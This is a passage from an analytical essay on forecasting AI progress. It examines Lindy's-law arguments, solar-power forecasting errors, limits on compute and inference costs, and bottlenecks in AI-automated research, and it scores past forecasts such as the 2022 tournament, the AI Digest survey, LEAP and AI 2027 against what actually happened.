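These are different trends, and they would end in different ways. If scores on Epoch AI's index went back to rising at their earlier, slower pace, the trend that began in 2024 would end, but the longer rise since 2019 would not. Alexander presents the law as a forecast of when a trend will next change shape, counting from its last change. The count should therefore start from the 2024 speedup, which gives 47% under his own rule. His 22% fits a looser question, whether AI will stop improving rapidly at all. The 47% is not the probability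 of a plateau, because it includes the chance that the trend bends upwards.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) rejects the step from the third premise to a prediction. If someone collects many things without looking at their ages, half of them will be in the first half of their lives. But once the age of one of them is known, the forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last. Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and the formula gave each a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six, he offered J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist who had popularised the formula, a $1,000 bet that the dog would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

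Gott used the ages of New York plays to predict how much longer they would run, with some success. Of the 44 plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% range. But that range runs from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age. For a seven-year-old trend in AI, it would mean another nine weeks to 273 years.

Caves would use the rule only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, and Ord agrees that further knowledge generally overrides it. Alexander similarly uses it as a default for people who treat AI as a mystery. It is a good argument against someone who claims ignorance but still expects progress to stop next year, though a much weaker one against someone who can name a resource that is running out. Ord also shows that the Lindy effect disappears if the risk of ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old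 age. The risk might rise the same way for a trend that needs exponentially growing inputs.

### Solar power, birth rates and aircraft

Alexander also lists trends that forecasters wrongly expected to level off. Solar power is the best documented. He attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted each edition's projection against what happened. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reports that the projections had been too low every year since 2002.

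The IEA expected solar capacity to keep growing, but its main scenario had the world adding about the same amount every year, even though annual additions had been rising exponentially. Each new edition started from the latest figure and again projected nearly flat additions. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, compared the scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions and concluded that the IEA treated government policy as the main driver of growth, perhaps the only one. On that assumption, annual additions stop growing when policies stop getting stronger.

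The assumption that solar additions will stay constant leaves out the effect of falling costs. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut the cost of a panel by 20% to 25%. Suppose the world has 500 gigawatts of solar power and adds 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years. The total would grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and costs would fall by 40% to 49%. At those prices, people would very likely buy more than 100 gigawatts of panels a year.

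The IEA's more ambitious solar scenarios were also low, so the agency can't explain all its errors by replying that a scenario with fixed policies is not a prediction. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who reviewed the editions from 1993 to 2022, write in pv magazine that even the 2022 scenario for net-zero emissions had annual additions peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024. Private forecasters made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected additions to reach no more than 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, a level the industry passed within about two years.

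A forecaster who has repeatedly predicted a plateau too early could still be right the next time. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, the 2025 edition forecasts solar additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, which is again close to the current level. In October 2025 the agency also cut its forecast for growth up to 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The old errors are a good reason to doubt the method behind these numbers, but they don't show that solar power will keep growing exponentially.

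Birth rates are a simpler case. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon flatten, but in many countries they kept falling. Alexander notes that they may recently have flattened in South Korea. Birth rates can't go below zero, so they have to stop falling at some point, but that doesn't help predict whether they will stop this decade.

Airspeed records leveled off after several successive kinds of engine had each reached their limits. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have predicted the limit of the last kind, and a good economist could have predicted that nobody would pay for the next. The economist's prediction matters as much as the engineer's, because it explains why no new kind of engine followed.

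Each expansion of solar power made the next one cheaper, whereas each increase in aircraft speed made the next more expensive, and few customers wanted the extra speed enough to pay for it. These differences in cost and demand are a better guide to whether progress will continue than the number of examples on either side, especially since Alexander deliberately collected mistaken forecasts of levelling off. A fair count would also include correct forecasts of a plateau.

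The price of a given AI ability falls quickly, as with solar panels, but the cost of reaching a new level of ability has been rising, as with faster aircraft.

### How fast the inputs can grow

The argument from causes is that AI has improved while companies have used more chips, electricity, money and staff, so if those inputs keep growing, there is reason to expect more progress.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending is still rising fast, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre at 946 megawatts in September, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The slower growth in computing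 power sold hasn't visibly slowed the rise in capability scores. Better algorithms may have made up the difference, or the effect may take time to appear.

80,000 Hours expects the inputs to AI progress to become scarcer between 2028 and 2032. Until now, the AI industry has grown partly by taking chips, power and skilled people away from other uses. If it keeps growing at recent rates, by 2032 it will use a huge share of all three, with little left to take. Money could also run short, because the next big step might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors would pay that only if they were already convinced that AI could replace human labour on a massive scale.

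This could happen abruptly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI uses a tenth of the world's advanced chips, its use of them grows 2.5-fold a year, and total production grows 1.3-fold a year. After about three and a half years AI would use every chip, and its use could then grow no faster than 1.3-fold a year. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in ability, that gain would then take nearly nine years instead of two and a half.

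That would be a severe slowdown, but not a plateau. 80,000 Hours likewise expects progress to slow after 2032 but continue, because companies will build more chip factories and design more efficient chips. The squeeze is a good reason not to extend today's rate to 2040, however long that rate has lasted, but it gives little reason to expect a halt in 2027.

### The cost of longer thinking

Ord has made a more specific case that recent gains will be hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning made reasoning models better at reasoning and also let them make good use of much longer chains of thought. Longer chains of thought cost the company more every time someone uses the model, whereas training is a one-time expense.

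In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two effects by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he believes Anthropic built it from. He estimated how much better the new model did when it wrote no more than the old one. The rest of the improvement came from writing more, up to 30 times as much.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
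|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute.

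While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, expanding it added little to the total compute. Once it uses as much compute as the rest of training, expanding it tenfold raises the total 5.5-fold. Figures from xAI, the developer of Grok 4, suggested that the model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that a further improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times Grok 4's total training compute. That would take five new data centres for every chip in the one used to train Grok 4, and as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

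The costs of using agents support the same conclusion. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR graph to work out what each model costs per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as METR's human engineers, on two-hour tasks. On tasks at the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially. He warns that the graph covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

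The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It accepts that longer thinking produced much of the gain, but disputes that the cost will persist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

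Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the graphs' horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. A newer algorithm has since shown more than twice the slope of an older one, though in much smaller experiments. Reinforcement learning has also done more than reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. According to 80,000 Hours, several AI researchers object that older models never managed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models ran, while newer ones can handle tasks that take people hours.

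These replies weaken the argument that progress will reach a lasting plateau more than the argument that costs at the frontier are rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the gain came with higher spending. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate how capable cheap models are, since these models tend to be more brittle in other uses.

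New abilities can keep getting more expensive at launch while the price of each existing ability keeps falling. Suppose each year's new ability costs three times as much at launch as the previous year's, and the price of any given ability falls fivefold a year. The wait before a new ability becomes affordable then grows by about eight months every year. Affordable AI keeps improving, but at about 60% of the pace of the most expensive AI. On those numbers, Ord would be right that real use will fall further behind METR's trend, and Epoch AI would also be right that no ability stays expensive for long.

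Events in 2026 count against the more pessimistic reading. METR's time horizons kept growing quickly after Ord published his estimates. Ord had also described pretraining growth as stalled, but Wiblin attributes the year's most striking jump, Claude Mythos, to a larger model. If Wiblin is right, at least one older method, training larger models, could still produce gains.

### One method after another

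The succession of methods that 80,000 Hours describes, from pretraining to human feedback to longer reasoning, is a reason to expect another new method when gains from today's methods level off. But the record is short. Under Laplace's rule, the calculation behind Ord's version of Lindy's law, the chance of another success after *n* in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful changes of method would make a fourth 80% likely, and two would make a third 75% likely. The rule treats each change as a separate trial, but the past changes all relied on the same rapid growth in computing power, so a shortage of chips could weaken every candidate for the next method at once. The list also leaves out methods that failed, because people compile it by looking back at what worked.

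In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies Lindy's law to the arrival of the next method. After t years without a new method, the law gives a chance of s/(t + s) that one arrives within the next s years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years ago. The median wait for an equally important idea should therefore be another nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years.

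Alexander offers these numbers to show people who think language models can't reach human-level AI that needing a new method doesn't make it decades away. The numbers are less reassuring for anyone who expects steady progress, because if language models stopped improving and only an idea as big as the transformer could help, the median outcome would be a nine-year plateau.

Alexander expects a much shorter gap. He thinks companies already have proposals for new methods but little reason to bet on untested ideas while the current method still works. If progress stalled, he would expect one of these proposals to succeed after a few months of confusion. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and a new method could use today's data centres immediately. There are also far more researchers now, which may offset the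 increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

This is plausible, but it depends on at least one of the waiting proposals being good. Outsiders can't check that, and the companies may not know either. Ge and colleagues' two-part model assumes instead that horizons will flatten unless a new breakthrough arrives. The record somewhat supports Alexander's view, because reasoning models appeared just as the returns from larger models were shrinking.

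Progress may continue without a single new method to succeed the current one. In its February update, 80,000 Hours found no sign of a new method behind the latest models. It thought the gains more probably came from many small improvements, such as better training data, more efficient reinforcement learning and better tools around the models. Such gains multiply, so five separate 15% improvements in efficiency would together about double it. A trend that has many small sources is less likely to stop suddenly than one that depends on the next major idea, though all the sources can still become harder to improve.

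### AI research done by AI

AI itself could become the next source of progress by speeding up AI research, which is the main reason to expect progress to accelerate. But AI's help doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the remaining discoveries may become harder more quickly than AI becomes more helpful.

Suppose each step forward takes 20% more work than the last but also makes research 30% faster. Each step then takes 1.2/1.3, or 92%, of the time of the one before, and progress accelerates. If each step makes research only 10% faster, each takes 1.2/1.1 times as long as the last, or 9% longer. Progress can therefore slow even while AI speeds up research. As 80,000 Hours points out, a company where AI writes 90% to 95% of the code may only be keeping up its old pace.

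Work that AI can't speed up sets a further limit. If AI makes a share *a* of research *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast. Suppose programming is half of the work. Even if AI did all of it instantly, research would only double in speed. Much of the rest consists of choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish, and experiments need chips. A company with a million automated researchers and no extra chips would have a million ideas queuing for the same machines. The automated researchers would need chips too, so they would compete with their own experiments.

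The 1.9-fold speedup that METR found at Anthropic gives some idea of how tight this limit is. If AI caused all of it, the work that AI doesn't speed up took at most 1/1.9, or 53%, of the original time. If that share is 53%, AI has already delivered nearly all the acceleration it can. If it is 10%, research could still become ten times as fast as it was before the speedup. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, which favours a smaller share.

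The share can also change. AI could design experiments that need fewer chips, and the falling cost of a given ability suggests that researchers can repeat last year's experiments for much less. But the most important experiments may be the largest, which no one can run cheaply. In that case the supply of chips would still limit the pace of progress, and the squeeze that 80,000 Hours expects between 2028 and 2032 would slow both automated and human researchers.

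## How past forecasts of AI progress scored

Nobody can calculate when chips, money or new methods will run out, so every forecast of AI progress relies partly on judgement. Since 2022 several groups have published AI forecasts with dates and numbers, and enough of those dates have passed to check how good that judgement has been.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have since been settled. Four of those were about AI. For three of them, participants forecast the top score on a benchmark: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects)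 and QuALITY (questions about long passages). For the fourth, they forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
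| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the experts did better on all four questions. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the questions are related. If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. At the other extreme, if the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the joint probabilities would be 2.3% and 8.6%, and the ratio would be less than 4. The true ratio is probably nearer 4 than 65, because all four results could be explained by language models improving faster than people expected in 2022.

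Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The experts again expected more change in green technology, but this time they were further off than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that technology advances faster than cautious forecasters expect.

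Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. These results give only limited support for extending AI trends, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, not just the four on AI, and the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

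### Whether METR's trend predicted olympiad gold

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The cut-off for gold was 35. If the model had scored one point fewer, the 2.3% chance of gold that superforecasters gave would have looked sensible, although the model's ability would have been practically the same.

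After the contest, some forecasters argued that METR's time horizons had made the result predictable. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Companies' internal models might be six months ahead of their public ones, so the models in the contest might have been nine months ahead of o3. If horizons in mathematics double every three months, the horizon would have doubled three times in that period, to 160 minutes. Contestants get nine hours for six problems, an average of 90 minutes each, so a model with a 160-minute horizon should do well.

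The people who made this argument chose the six-month lead and the three-month doubling time when they already knew the result. The table gives results for other values. A gold medal required the equivalent of five complete solutions, so the last column gives the chance of solving at least five of the six problems. The calculation uses METR's formula, with an 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, and treats the problems as independent 90-minute tasks.

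| Doubling time | Months of progress since o3 | 80% horizon | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | 27 minutes | 21% |
| 7 months | 9 | 49 minutes | 42% |
| 4 months | 3 | 34 minutes | 28% |
| 4 months | 9 | 95 minutes | 67% |
| 3 months | 3 | 40 minutes | 35% |
| 3 months | 9 | 160 minutes | 82% |

Even the least favourable row gives a 21% chance of gold, so anyone who trusted METR's trend in the spring of 2025 should have taken that possibility seriously. Whether gold was *likely* depends on the row. The calculation is generous in some ways, because Olympiad problems vary greatly in difficulty, and because contestants are much faster at them than most skilled adults, so 90 minutes of a contestant's time represents a longer task on METR's scale. But models tend to have longer horizons in mathematics than in software, which would raise the chance of gold.

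Forecasting from a different starting point makes gold look unlikely. In May 2025, Deep Think scored about 50% on the American national olympiad. Going from 50% to 80% on problems of the same length takes about two doublings, or six months even at the fastest pace in the table, and the international contest was two months away.

The method did better than chance but not brilliantly when one of its supporters used it to make a forecast. In July 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, was 45%, and he expected more than 80% by the end of the year. The result was 72.6%. The tournament's participants couldn't have used METR's trend, because METR published it three years after they made their forecasts.

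### Forecasts for 2025, before and after o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey for the website AI Digest that asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the public or the average AI researcher did. Epoch AI scored the results.

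| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
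| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Much of the accuracy of the survey's median FrontierMath forecast, 40%, was luck. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey, with a FrontierMath score of 24% when the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast of around 10%, about 30 points below the eventual outcome. o3 passed that forecast before the year had begun. People who answered afterwards had a median of around 50%, about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between the two. If the survey had closed before the announcement, Epoch AI would have reported a large underestimate.

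Respondents who answered after o3 were right to raise their forecasts but raised them somewhat too far. About half of the overshoot may come from their starting figure of 24%, which was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. The rise from 18.7% to 40.7% is a gain of 22 points, while a forecast of 50% from a base of 24% implies a gain of 26. Epoch AI's reviewer admits to overshooting by more, having expected the score to clear 50% easily and thought 75% reasonable.

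An outdated figure also explains part of the Cybench miss, but here the forecast was too low. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Starting from 45%, that gain would have made the forecast 72% and halved the error. Some respondents had also assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

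Other outcomes depend on who measures them. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high by Epoch AI's figure, but Stanford's AI Index shows scores rising from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. If the Index is right about the end of 2025, the forecast was too low.

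Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. For the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That average is very close to the intended 80%, but only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and five outcomes are too few to establish that a group is well calibrated. For revenue, the ranges contained the outcome 58% of the time.

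Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. Someone with a long timeline can still expect rapid benchmark gains if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. One year of scores therefore can't show whose timeline is right.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

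The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), which is much more effort than most expert surveys get.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. Most panellists expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The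 best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

He identifies two mistakes. One was averaging an old rate of progress with a new one. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would slow to its earlier pace, and many of his numbers ended up about halfway between the two. If a horizon doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every four on the fast one, then after two years it has grown 11-fold or 64-fold. With a doubling time halfway between, 5.5 months, it grows 21-fold, about a third of the increase on the fast trend.

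Splitting the difference is a reasonable way to avoid a very large error when only one number is allowed, but it poorly describes what the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the pace will either fall back or hold should expect a result near 11 or near 64, with 21 less likely than either. It would be better to publish both figures with a probability for each, and to update the probabilities as new models come out.

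Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Percentages can't keep doubling, since doubling 60% gives 120%. Odds work better because they have no upper limit. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. Doubling the odds would raise 10% to about 18% and 40% to about 57%.

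| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Odds of success | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | 1 to 49 | |
| December 2024 (o3, as later measured by Epoch AI) | 18.7% | 1 to 4.3 | 11 |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | 1 to 1.5 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 16 to 1 | 23 |

Extrapolating the odds would have improved Todd's forecast, but not enough. The odds tripled in the year after o3, and tripling them again gives 67% for the end of 2026, which is twice Todd's forecast but still far below 94%. Measured in odds, progress jumped, then was fairly slow for a year, then was very fast for nine months. (Odds exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%, so the factors of 11 and 23 are rough.) Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, and on this benchmark that may have contributed more to his error than his choice of scale did.

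Looking at the problems one by one was also a poor guide to how high scores would go. An October 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models available then, which had collectively solved 57% of it at least once. That may have been right about those models, but the score has since reached 94%, so FrontierMath is also nearly saturated.

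### Money and jobs

Forecasters did worst on revenue. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was about half the actual figure. The survey again used an outdated starting number, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised a typical forecast to $19.2 billion at most. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. LEAP's superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be an overcorrection.

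Investment forecasts were no more accurate. LEAP's median expert expected global private investment in AI to be $260 billion in 2030, but The Decoder reports $285.9 billion for the United States alone in 2025. The two figures may not have been measured in the same way.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on total output or employment. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This was a safe forecast, as "no large change within 18 months" would be for almost any national statistic. It also does little to separate rival views of AI, because someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects explosive growth in 2029 would both have predicted a normal economy in 2026. Forecasts of how fast AI would spread through work were again slightly low. Most panellists thought AI would assist with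 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were almost the only forecasters who were too optimistic, and that they were only slightly so. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. That error is small in months but can be large in proportion, since taking 18 months instead of six means progress at a third of the stated speed. By the same proportion, something they predict within five years could arrive up to ten years late.

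AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, the one about olympiad gold. The four failures were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists.

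These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the website and Todd score predictions differently. The website chooses the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and marks each one right or wrong, so a prediction that comes true four months late counts as wrong, just like one that is decades off. Todd measures how late the predictions were, which is more useful for correcting a forecast, but his method can't yet handle claims that haven't come true. Some of the boldest predictions are also still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027".

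*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its forecast pace to be compared with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures through the end of 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026, with more data, they raised that estimate to about 75%. A year of predicted progress takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

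Their 65% figure comes from grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, even on the earlier data. The 65% also combines errors in opposite directions. The scenario was too fast on most measures, but it put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The writers' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so they should have expected roughly this result, with progress somewhat behind schedule.

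### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics, where the median forecast was about 28 years too late. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By Todd's account, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem like those on the Millennium list until about 2054. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems, after thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

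A median doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to 2026, though other forecasts help a little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Now that AI has solved one, the first group's forecasts have become more credible relative to the second's by a factor of at least 2.7. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

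The researchers who answered may not have been the best informed. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. A researcher who had spent 2024 on an academic computer vision project might have known little about what reasoning models were starting to do in mathematics.

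These researchers also don't usually have a firm view of distant dates, since their answers change with the wording of the question. In all four AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines outdoing people at every *occupation* was decades later than the date for every *task*. It should be no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap in years |
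|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for every task moved 19 years earlier over eight years of remarkable progress in AI, but replacing one word in the question moves it at least 56 years later. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that respondents make up an answer on the spot because they have never considered the question in those terms. He also points to a smaller mismatch from 2016, when researchers gave 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying unfamiliar images, but also gave a 50% chance that it could do so by 2026.

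Even careful panels have trouble with wording. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of it happening. Critics objected, including in the post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), and the institute restored the original wording, according to an update to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share can differ from the probability because a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

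### Forecasts that settle early

The timing of the scoring can also create an apparent bias. In 2023 Alexander graded forecasts for the 32 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in both 2016 and 2022. By his count, six of the 2016 forecasts had proved too early and six too late, an excellent record. Of the 2022 forecasts, nine had proved too late and none too early. He concluded that the 2022 group had done terribly.

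Part of that difference was inevitable. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could have arrived earlier than forecast but not later. The researchers still did badly, because eight of the nine milestones arrived outside the range they had considered likely, and some had happened before the survey began. But ChatGPT alone reached five of the nine, so those five are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

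The same problem affects other scores. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament asked what year AI would win gold, and it could enter the 2025 results only because the gold came early. Without it, the average probabilities are still low, rising from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. Many of the forecasts Todd wrote about in October 2026 were for the end of that year, so those that AI had already passed counted as too slow, but those that were too fast couldn't fail until January.

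The AI Digest survey avoids this, because all its questions had the same deadline and Epoch AI scored them after it had passed. Its benchmark forecasts were much less one-sided, with two medians almost exact, two too low and one too high. Its respondents were also unusually bullish and well informed. Together, the scores suggest that people who don't follow AI closely have expected much too little progress on benchmarks, while the forecasts of people who do have been roughly right or somewhat low.

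Even that conclusion rests on a short and unusual period. Most of the forecasts scored here shared one large uncertainty, whether the fast trend of 2024 would last, and it did. If progress had returned to its earlier pace in 2025, many of them would have looked too high, and Todd's compromise between the two rates would have looked overconfident in the other direction. A correction learned from these years, such as doubling whatever the experts say, will work for the next few only if experts keep making the same mistake. Todd says he had fixed both of his own mistakes by the end of 2025.

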